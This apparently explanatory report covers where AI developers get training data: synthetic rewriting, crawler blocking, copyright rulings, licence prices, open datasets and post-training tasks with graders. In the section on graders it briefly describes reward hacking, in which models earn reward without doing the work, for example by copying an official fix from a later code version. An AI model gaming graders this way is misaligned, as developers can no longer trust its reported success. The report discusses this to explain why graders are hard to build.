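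With a 32% share and a rewriter as large as the new model, this is ⅔ × 0.32 × 1, or about 21%. A rewriter a tenth the size adds about 2%. In the experiment's large run, SmolLM2 was less than a twelfth the size of the new model and added 1.7%.

(The formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source, and that chips work as efficiently when a model writes as when it trains. The second assumption often holds if the developer processes many short documents at once. The cost of training the rewriter is extra.)

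A small builder can avoid nearly all of this cost by using text that others have already generated. Niklaus and colleagues published FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens that SmolLM2 rewrote from web pages, along with the software and instructions for making more. Generating the collection took about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $44,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. An earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, written by a model with 70 billion parameters, took about 352,000 hours. The smallest mid-tier run needs 1.8 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, so FinePhrase alone would provide 27% of them.

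A frontier company has to make its own rewritten text, because nobody has published a rewriter that has more knowledge than the company's best models, and FinePhrase is far too small. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP could train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. At a 32% share, about 13 trillion of those tokens would be rewritten. A rewriter as large as the model would use about 10^26 FLOP to produce them, ten times the compute of the largest mid-tier run. A rewriter the size of SmolLM2 would use about 9×10^22 FLOP, less than 0.02% of the run's compute. The experiments suggest that small rewriters are good enough, but only for training models with a few billion parameters.

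So even in the expensive case, the leaders can afford to rewrite text, which supports the view that computation can make up for missing data. But rewriting would delay a shortage less than the cost figures might suggest. A 32% share reduces the need for human text by about a third. If training sets grow 2.4× a year, as in the 2028 forecast, that share would delay a shortage by only about five months, and a 71% share would delay it by about 17 months.

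### How much recent models use

Many developers who describe their training data report using synthetic text, but few say exactly how much. Niklaus and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and a 2025 Nvidia model among those pretrained with hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, though 500 billion tokens would be only about 3% of a 15-trillion-token training set. The developers of Soofi S, Mellum2 and Motif 3 also used synthetic text in 2026.

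Some collections are larger. For Nemotron-CC, researchers had models rephrase two trillion tokens of web text. Kang and colleagues thought in 2025 that developers used synthetic text less for their largest models than for small ones. This agrees with the researchers' projections, in which larger models benefit less from a high share of synthetic text. However, the largest developers publish so little that their use of it could have grown since then without outsiders knowing.

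### Facts that the source does not contain

Rewriting can present a fact in many ways, but it can't reliably supply one that is missing from the source. The model doing the rewriting may add the missing fact if it learned it in training, and may otherwise invent something. Several of the ten example rewrites that Roberts and colleagues print contain errors, including wrong arithmetic, invented details and a statement about biology that contradicts the original. They chose the examples to illustrate different styles and didn't measure how often such errors occur.

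One original is a web page about an African Union development programme. SmolLM2's rewrite gives 1999 as the year five countries created the programme, a date that appears nowhere on the page, and leaves out nearly everything the page explains about how the programme is run. A model trained only on the rewrite would learn the unsupported date and miss most of the page's content. In maths and programming, a computer can often check the result automatically, but there is no such check for most web pages.

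These errors probably matter more in languages with little text. A model has to know a language well to rewrite text in it well, and Niklaus and colleagues tested their rewriting model only in English. Rewriting might help the Tamil team behind Agaram get more from its limited text, but it wouldn't add the local history and public records missing from that text. The team would need the original documents, and permission to use them, to add those.

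## Blocked websites, copyright and the price of licensed text

Estimates of how much text the web holds include pages that developers may not be able to copy. Since 2023, more and more website owners have barred the programs that collect training text, and authors and publishers have sued several companies that used their work. If this continues, rich companies may be able to pay for text that other developers can no longer get, as the access view predicts.

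### How websites refuse crawlers

A crawler starts from a list of web addresses. It downloads each page and adds the links it finds to the list. Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot, while OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect pages for those companies' own models.

Website owners usually refuse crawlers with a small text file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that should stay out and the parts of the site they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. Owners can also forbid copying or AI training in their terms of service. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but owners may be able to use them in a lawsuit. The strongest method is to detect crawlers when they connect and block them. Many owners leave this to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites.

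Website owners used to tolerate crawling because search engines sent them visitors. AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, when Google's search crawler crawled about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. OpenAI crawled 1,700 pages per visitor and Anthropic crawled 73,000.

Reports differ on how often AI companies obey robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies from 2025 which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. But TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests bypassed it in the second quarter of that year, and Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter as 30%. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, so it has a financial interest in the problem.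 Its figures also include programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user has just asked a question, which makes them weaker evidence about the collection of training text. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Perplexity argue robots.txt may not apply to those visits, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file.

### How much text owners have closed off

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data comes from, carried out the first large audit of these refusals, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). The group examined 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three public training sets, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service to track changes from 2016 to April 2024.

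In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three sets came from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted the use of about half the text in some way.

These figures overstate what any single developer had lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it refused only one crawler. Among the largest sites in one of the sets, those refusing OpenAI held 26% of the text, compared with 13% for Anthropic, 13% for Common Crawl and 4% for Meta. Less well-known developers probably met fewer refusals, since a site owner has to know a crawler's name to list it.

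Later studies cover more websites but mostly count sites rather than text. In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot entirely and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Blocking was more common among popular sites, with a quarter of the top thousand blocking GPTBot. Among news outlets, 55% of those that a media-rating service judged highly factual blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those it rated low.

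Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of the sites it checked refuse AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% refuse all bots. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 2025 count, in which 4% of sites refused Google's search crawler. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, may use a looser definition of refusal, or many sites may make an exception for Google.

Some site owners are also becoming more selective about which crawlers they allow. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) finds that rules explicitly allowing GPTBot tripled in a year, although sites still refuse training crawlers more often than crawlers that help answer users' questions.

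All of these counts miss some of the blocking by Cloudflare, which can happen without any change to robots.txt. Cloudflare began refusing AI crawlers by default in July 2025. According to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* (2026), Cloudflare planned to extend this default to crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI, starting on 15 September 2026. The new default covers pages with advertisements on new sites and on free accounts, unless the owner opts out.

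The change partly targets Google, whose main crawler serves both purposes. A website owner who blocks it risks disappearing from search results. Cloudflare claims that Google can therefore reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. Cloudflare sells the blocking tools and wants Google to separate its crawlers, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But if the figure is roughly right, an established search company has an advantage that other developers can't easily buy.

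### Paying to crawl

In 2025 Cloudflare also introduced a way for site owners to charge crawlers. The owner sets a price per page, which an AI company must pay to get the text. A year later this was still in a closed trial, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*, and Cloudflare was moving to a different system in which owners earn money when their text appears in an AI answer. The new system's first partners were two smaller companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. In July 2026 Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that will let owners charge for any page or dataset (Lohe 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*).

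There is still no public going rate for crawling a page, and the newer system pays for pages used in answers rather than in training. A page about this week's restaurants in a ski resort is valuable when someone asks a chatbot about them, even if it adds almost nothing to a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

Blocking seems to help large publishers negotiate. The chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc told investors that AI companies were "really coming to the table" now that the publisher could block them. Cloudflare says some local news sites expect to earn more from licences than from advertising, but it hasn't shown how common this is.

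### What American courts have decided

American law allows people to use copyrighted work without permission if the use is "fair". Judges consider why someone used the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they copied and whether the copying harms the original's market. Most of the argument in AI cases is about purpose and market harm. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

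In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them for this purpose. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's use of pirate libraries, from which it had downloaded more than seven million copies of books (Lee, 2025, *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win*).

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour against thirteen authors, but on narrower grounds. He found that the authors hadn't offered meaningful evidence that AI-written books would flood the market for theirs, and warned that companies would generally need to pay for such copying.

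On 29 September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence, so ROSS used training material that a contractor had based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law. The Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use, because the new product served the same purpose as Westlaw and ROSS could have trained on the court opinions, which are free. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court told ROSS that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying.

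ROSS's product could only find existing passages, not write new text. The Third Circuit said this set the case apart from those about chatbots, so its ruling doesn't overturn the two from California, but it conflicts with them on licence fees. The court counted the loss of a growing market for training licences as harm to Thomson Reuters. Judge Alsup had held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to profit from such a market. Judge Chhabria had thought it circular to count lost fees for a transformative use as harm, since a developer owes a fee only if its use was unfair. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests reading the rulings together so that evidence about licences matters only once a court has decided that the training wasn't transformative.

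The largest open case combines lawsuits by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found no ruling by 5 November. In a statement filed in the case, the US Justice Department supported treating training as transformative.

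Whether training is fair use will determine what publishers can charge for. If it is, a developer needs only a lawful copy, and publishers can charge for access to pages they would otherwise block. If it isn't, publishers can also charge for permission to train, even on text the developer already has.

### Opt-outs in Europe and the Japanese exception

A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online material must reserve it in a machine-readable way. Developers commonly accept robots.txt as such a signal, which gives the file a legal importance in Europe that it lacks elsewhere. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of.

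Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, most companies must list the top 10% of web domains, ranked by how much text they supplied, while smaller ones list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Open-source models aren't exempt. The paperwork is manageable for a small developer, but publishers can use the list to decide which developers to pursue.

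Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis if the purpose isn't to enjoy the content. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception doesn't cover copying that would unreasonably harm the owner, such as copying a database that the owner sells for analysis. A developer in Japan can therefore train on much of the public web at little legal risk, though websites can still block its crawler.

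### What licensed text costs

Most known prices for licensed text come from press reports, because companies rarely publish their contracts. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors of selected non-fiction books a share of $5,000 per title for a three-year training licence.

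These amounts are small for a frontier company but large for anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which is about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, even the largest mid-tier run would cost about $10 million, a sixth of one year's payment to Reddit.

The best-known price comes from the settlement that followed Judge Alsup's ruling, in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for its pirated copies, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so the settlement comes to 2.4 cents per token. At that price, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would cost $360 billion, over 700 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

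The arithmetic is right, but $360 billion is not a realistic estimate of what training text would cost. Fifteen trillion tokens would be 120 million books, nearly as many as Google in 2010 estimated had ever been published. The result also changes enormously with the choice of price:

| Basis for the price | Per book | Cents per token | Cost of 15 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | 4 | $600 billion |
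| Anthropic settlement, per book covered | $3,000 | 2.4 | $360 billion |
| Anthropic settlement, spread over all seven million copies | about $210 | 0.17 | $25 billion |
| Buying and scanning a printed book, if that costs $20 | $20 | 0.016 | $2.4 billion |

Anthropic's settlement over pirated books isn't a market price for training text, because the company was paying to avoid a trial over how it got the books. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement, so a company might pay far more to settle than the text was worth to it. The payment also covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives no right to train on the books in future. Baker Botts notes that patent courts treat licences agreed under threat of a lawsuit with similar caution.

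The HarperCollins price came from an ordinary offer, but it was for selected titles, and a buyer wouldn't pay as much for an average web page. The news deals can include current articles, the right to show them in answers and protection from a lawsuit, so it's unclear how much of the money is for training. These prices are therefore weak evidence that computation can't replace missing text.

For books, the ruling on scanning matters more than any of the licences. Buying and scanning a million printed books at $20 each would cost $20 million and provide 125 billion tokens. A frontier company can easily afford that, but it is twice the cost of a mid-tier developer's largest training run.

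### Free collections of text

A developer can start pretraining on free public datasets, without crawling the web or buying text. FineWeb, a filtered collection of English pages from Common Crawl, had about 15 trillion tokens when Hugging Face released it in 2024. DCLM's main collection is more strictly filtered and has about 4 trillion. Either would be enough for the smallest mid-tier run, at 1.8 trillion tokens.

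However, text that is free to download may still be under copyright. FineWeb has an open licence, but it covers only the collection. The people who wrote the individual pages still hold their rights, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They built a stricter collection from works whose copyright has expired or whose owners have explicitly allowed anyone to use, change and share them. It has eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and transcripts of YouTube videos. They left out text written by models, because it is unclear whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce text that others may freely license.

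Eight terabytes is roughly 2 trillion tokens, but filtering removes much of that. To train a model on 1 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues planned to repeat the best and smallest sources up to six times. A mid-tier run on openly licensed text alone would therefore need even more repetition.

Other languages have less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a sixteenth of the German text used to train Soofi S, though the Soofi S total includes repeats and synthetic text.

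### What models lose on permitted text

The strictest rule is to train only on openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different collections. FineWeb gave the best results on most tests. The openly licensed Common Pile did better on two tests of school and academic knowledge but much worse on everyday common sense, probably because it contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

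They also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was especially good at programming. The second was trained on the same mixture for about twice as long and was competitive with Llama 2 7B, even though its training repeated some sources up to 16 times.

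Both Comma models were well behind Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on most tests. Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of licensing itself, but a developer restricted to open licences couldn't match that amount of text. By the 6ND rule, the longer Comma run took about 8×10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the smallest mid-tier run, and nobody has shown that the approach works at larger scales. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that TinyComma, a newer model with only 1.8 billion parameters, did better than other models of its size trained on permissively licensed text, but not as well as models trained on text with greater copyright risk.

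A milder rule is to use any public page unless its owner has opted out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied this rule to FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. They removed every page whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the remaining pages.

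A model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 across ten general tests, and one trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8, so the opt-outs made little difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave an average of 42.6. So little was lost probably because other sites often republish news or report the same facts. The model trained on the reduced collection was worse, however, at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims.

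Medicine was the main exception. In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, once with and once without pages from medical sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of public health and science questions. These gains are small, and scores varied by about two points even on a test where the type of added text made little difference.

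The experiment with the two collections also didn't test the main problem for a frontier developer, which is having less text overall. Both models saw the same number of tokens, so it measured only the effect of losing certain kinds of text. Still, an 8% smaller stock would bring the forecast shortage forward by only about five weeks if training sets grow 2.4× a year. If developers also had to obey the terms of service that Longpre and colleagues found on sites with about half the text, the shortage would arrive nine or ten months earlier.

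### Whether early crawlers keep an advantage

Refusals apply to future visits, so companies that crawled a site before it closed may still have its text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages in the FineWeb-Edu dataset that Common Crawl had collected from popular sites before 2024. More than 20% of the sampled text came from sites that refused Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025.

A newcomer can still download most of that text, because Common Crawl and Hugging Face haven't removed it. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but doesn't generally apply later refusals to its old archives. The newcomer loses the pages only if it chooses to respect the owners' current wishes or the law requires it to. Companies that ran their own crawlers have a more lasting advantage, because the indexed web holds about four times as much text as Common Crawl, and nobody can now collect the old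 pages from sites that have since closed.

Public collections can also disappear. The Pile, an influential open dataset from 2020, was targeted by copyright takedown notices. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) records that users of a Finnish news agency's archive lost their licence for the full text in February 2025. Such an archive can be hard to replace in a language as small as Finnish.

The quality of new English text hasn't obviously suffered. In FineWeb, the share of text that an automatic grader rates as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. But reliable news has become scarcer. The share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Companies that crawled the web early can't make up for that with their old pages, which contain no recent news. A company with a licence can get recent news, and the Wall Street Journal,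 the Washington Post and Le Monde all admit OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others.

### Who bears the cost

Copyright has cost the richest developers the most so far. Authors and publishers have sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford large settlements, while a university with a free model has little money to pay. Universities also have better legal protection. The US Copyright Office considers non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the original works likely to be fair use, and European researchers have their own copyright exception. Smaller builders can get licences too, as the developers of Soofi S did for German newspapers.

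For ordinary English text, small builders have lost little. They can still use the same free collections, and the experiments suggest that respecting opt-outs hardly affects a model's general ability.

Small companies that need specialised text are in a harder position, because they can't use the research exceptions and lack the money for licences or lawsuits. Legal uncertainty alone can limit what they release. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model for analysing medical research. Its developer trained one version on 2,657 articles, of which only 1,431 had permissive licences. It was unclear whether a model trained on the rest could have an open licence, so the developer kept that version private and released another whose specialised training used only the 1,431.

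The owner of specialised text may also refuse to sell to a competitor at any price, as Thomson Reuters did with ROSS. ROSS lost its case after six years in court, and The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the company no longer operates.

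## Data that is not on the public web

Much of the data that developers now want for post-training has to be created, unlike the Westlaw headnotes that Thomson Reuters sued ROSS for copying. A developer can pay experts to write problems and judge answers, or record what people do with its products. A few companies also hold enormous amounts of private writing in posts and messages. If the access view is right, the companies with the most money and users will use such data to stay ahead.

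### Why post-training needs different data

The web mostly contains finished work. A public code site has the corrected program, but rarely the commands the programmer tried before finding the mistake. Pretraining also teaches a model to imitate likely text, whether or not the text is right. To carry out a long task, a model needs practice and feedback on which attempts succeeded.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They trace the current wave of training on practice problems to OpenAI's o1, which worked on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers have since moved on to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) attributes all the improvement between releases within a generation, such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5,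 to post-training, because both use the same pretrained model. Outsiders can't easily check this claim for a closed model. If it is right, a company can improve its product several times without any new web text.

### How a task becomes a training signal

To make a model better at using spreadsheets, for example, a developer needs a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a file of sales figures, an instruction to make a table of revenue by region, and a program, called a grader, that compares the model's table with a correct one. The model attempts the task many times, and the grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions it took in better-than-average attempts.

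If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is about 0.06. Each success is 0.94 above the average and each failure 0.06 below it, so the successes have a strong effect on the model although nobody has written out the correct steps. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each of n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

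1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. Tasks that have become too easy for a leading company's model may still suit a follower's weaker model.

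The grader is the hardest part to get right. Models find ways to earn the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In a programming task, a model may find the official fix in a later version of the same code. Interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one said it took "many many iterations" to achieve. Some work, such as making slide presentations, has no single correct answer. For that task, according to ChinaTalk, a supplier might hire consultants and designers to write scoring criteria.

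Developers can also keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It needs only one good attempt per task. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the frontier tend to prefer this method because large-scale training with rewards is hard to run.

### What tasks cost and what companies spend

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a task costs between $200 and $2,000, though an unusually complex programming task can cost $20,000. The simulated software costs extra. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks often cost more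 than the software. For example, 300 tasks at $1,000 each cost $300,000, which is 15 times the price of a $20,000 website copy.

The best-known figure for a leading company's spending comes from a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The report described discussions, so Anthropic may have spent a different amount. Lambert's remark about Anthropic's billion-dollar data budgets may be based on the same report, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

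Suppliers' revenues give a better idea of what developers pay. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write tasks and judge answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. These figures come from The Information's account of a financial document, relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists, so most of what developers pay is for skilled people's time.

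Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts annualized gross revenue at $2 billion for Mercor and, for its competitors, at over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. Together, the three companies bring in about $3.5 billion a year from all their customers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). The comparison leaves out other suppliers and the developers' own teams, which have been taking over more of the work, but computing is still by far the larger expense for frontier developers.

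A mid-tier builder, by contrast, could easily spend more on tasks than on pretraining. Ten thousand tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million, while the largest mid-tier training run costs roughly $10 million at the rate Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate implies.

A builder that bought expert data would also need computing power to train on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* considers a demanding task that the model attempts 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that task costs $480 in one training run and $2,400 in five. Mechanize sells tasks and wants developers to pay for better ones, and its price per token may be well above what a large developer pays to run its own model. But if the figure is even roughly right, using 10,000 such tasks once would take $4.8 million of computing.

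### Free and machine-written environments

Some environments are free. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for them and pays bounties for new ones, including AI research tasks and questions from textbooks. NeMo Gym, a free software library from Nvidia, provides tools for building environments and some ready-made ones. Mathematics and programming are the easiest subjects for a small builder to cover, since they need little simulated software and developers have already produced many tasks. Some free environments come from well-known benchmarks, and a model that trains on those will score better on the benchmarks without necessarily being better at other work.

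Models can write environments too. The blogger leehanchung (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, cites an average cost of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, a system that does this. That is a tiny fraction of the price of a human-built website copy, but a low price doesn't show that a model learns anything useful. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many people quickly generate a copy of a website that turns out to be too buggy to use. Several interviewees considered quality control harder than finding experts, and cheap generation makes that problem larger. Model-written environments probably work best where a program can check the answer reliably, as in mathematics.

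### Records of what users do

Every use of a model can leave a record, and developers turn these records into training data. An expert can write a better answer to a realistic request taken from a conversation. When a user chooses between two answers, the developer can record that preference. A code editor can record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and how they changed it afterwards. When an agent (a model that carries out many steps with software tools) finishes a job, the developer can keep the steps as an example, and can also save the starting files and turn the job into a new task.

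The company that runs a product usually has the fullest records of how people use it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can see what programmers do with a suggestion even when another company's model wrote it. Barber and Denain name Cursor as a company that can build training tasks from such data. A developer that releases its model's parameters gets no usage data from people who run the model on their own computers. Developers often promise business customers not to train on their data, so the records of the most valuable work may be the hardest to use.

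The published evidence that these records improve models comes mostly from companies describing their own products. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on requests from its customers, with answers that paid contractors had written or ranked. Evaluators preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The contractors' work and the customers' requests both contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the requests alone helped.

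A more direct result comes from Cursor, which reported in 2025 that after training on users' reactions, its code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This shows that usage data can make a model better at the task the data comes from. But Cursor trained the model to increase acceptance, so the figures are weak evidence about its general ability.

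Outsiders can easily misread signs of such learning. In Lambert and Florian Brand's podcast *Open models recap*, Brand describes a preview of a DeepSeek model that improved from day to day in July 2026, and suspects a fast feedback loop. Lambert guesses instead that DeepSeek was uploading successive versions from the end of a training run.

A developer without many users may be able to buy records instead. In November 2026 Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of work. It also reported that a friend at DeepSeek had advised the founder of an application company to stop making products and sell his data. At the reported prices, ten thousand records of user actions would cost about $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

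Buyers pay those prices because they expect the records to help, but they may be wrong. Huxiu also reports that developers have started to compare models trained with and without a purchased dataset, and have blacklisted suppliers with messy data. Such comparisons are the best available test of what the records are worth. If developers published more of them, it would be much easier to judge how much a company gains from having many users.

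### Private posts, messages and email

Social platforms and messaging services hold far more text than the records of AI use, though most of it was never meant for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that closed content platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, or 1,000 trillion. The estimates use different methods:

| Source of text | Method | Estimate (trillion tokens) |
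| --- | --- | --- |
| Content platforms | Posts and comments on four large platforms, scaled up by each platform's share of web traffic | 760 |
| Instant messages | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's services, added up over the years | Over 1,000 |
| Email | Emails sent in one year, assuming that 10% are unique and average 50 words | 625 |

All three estimates are very rough. For content platforms, scaling up from Reddit gives 140 trillion tokens, while scaling up from Facebook gives 3,000 trillion. The messaging estimate seems to contain an error, because it converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, the average message should be about 7 tokens, which would raise the total by more than half. The email estimate covers a single year, so the stock from several years would be much larger.

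Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all the text from platforms and messages to the indexed web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand is growing so fast. They left email out of that total. If ten years of email came to 6,000 trillion tokens, it would delay the shortage by a little over another year at the same growth rate.

They also doubt that developers could use most of this text. People wrote it without expecting a company to train on it, so using it would seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. A trained model might also reveal personal details to strangers. Much of the text is probably also less useful than ordinary web pages. The average Facebook comment in their sample has 26 tokens, and short messages can't teach a model much about following a long argument.

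Their third objection is that different companies own the text, so no single training run could use it all. Private text could therefore do less to relieve a general shortage, but it could still help each owner compete. They estimate that Facebook's posts and comments total about 100 trillion tokens, three times as much text as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Meta's messaging services hold far more, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation, and not Meta, can read them.

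So far, owning private text hasn't been enough to put a company in front. In July 2026, Lambert published a ranking of developers on Interconnects, based on the performance of their best models. Meta was sixth and Google DeepMind seventh, while Moonshot, which had far fewer users than either company, was third. This counts against the idea that the companies with the most users automatically build the best models. It doesn't show that private text is useless, because Meta and Google may have used little of theirs.

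### Whether private data gives a lasting lead

The main argument for a lasting advantage is that companies with more revenue can spend more on data. Finance.ua's *Все китайские ИИ-компании вместе зарабатывают в 10 раз меньше* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that Anthropic's annual revenue is $65 billion and Moonshot's is about $1 billion. Spending $1 billion on data would take 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue and all of Moonshot's. Revenue also brings users, whose records can improve the product and attract more users.

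Leading companies can also pay for exclusive rights. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as an ordinary one. That premium makes sense if a supplier would otherwise expect to sell the same product to four or five customers. A leading company must therefore pay more for exclusivity when more developers would buy the product.

Suppliers have a strong reason to sell widely. Once they have made a dataset, another copy costs almost nothing, and Inc. Russia reports gross margins of 80% to 90% on ready-made data. ChinaTalk finds at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese developers. Chinese buyers, it says, reportedly ask for the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic buy, because those companies have already found out which ones work. It adds that an environment loses value as models improve, which encourages suppliers to sell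 it quickly. Even under an exclusive deal, the supplier's staff can use what they learned to build a similar product for someone else.

These sales may be large. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* (2026) puts spending by the six largest Chinese developers on American data suppliers at about $500 million a year. The figure is weak because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it comes from two data entrepreneurs citing market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China. However, it is seeking Chinese developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (2026).

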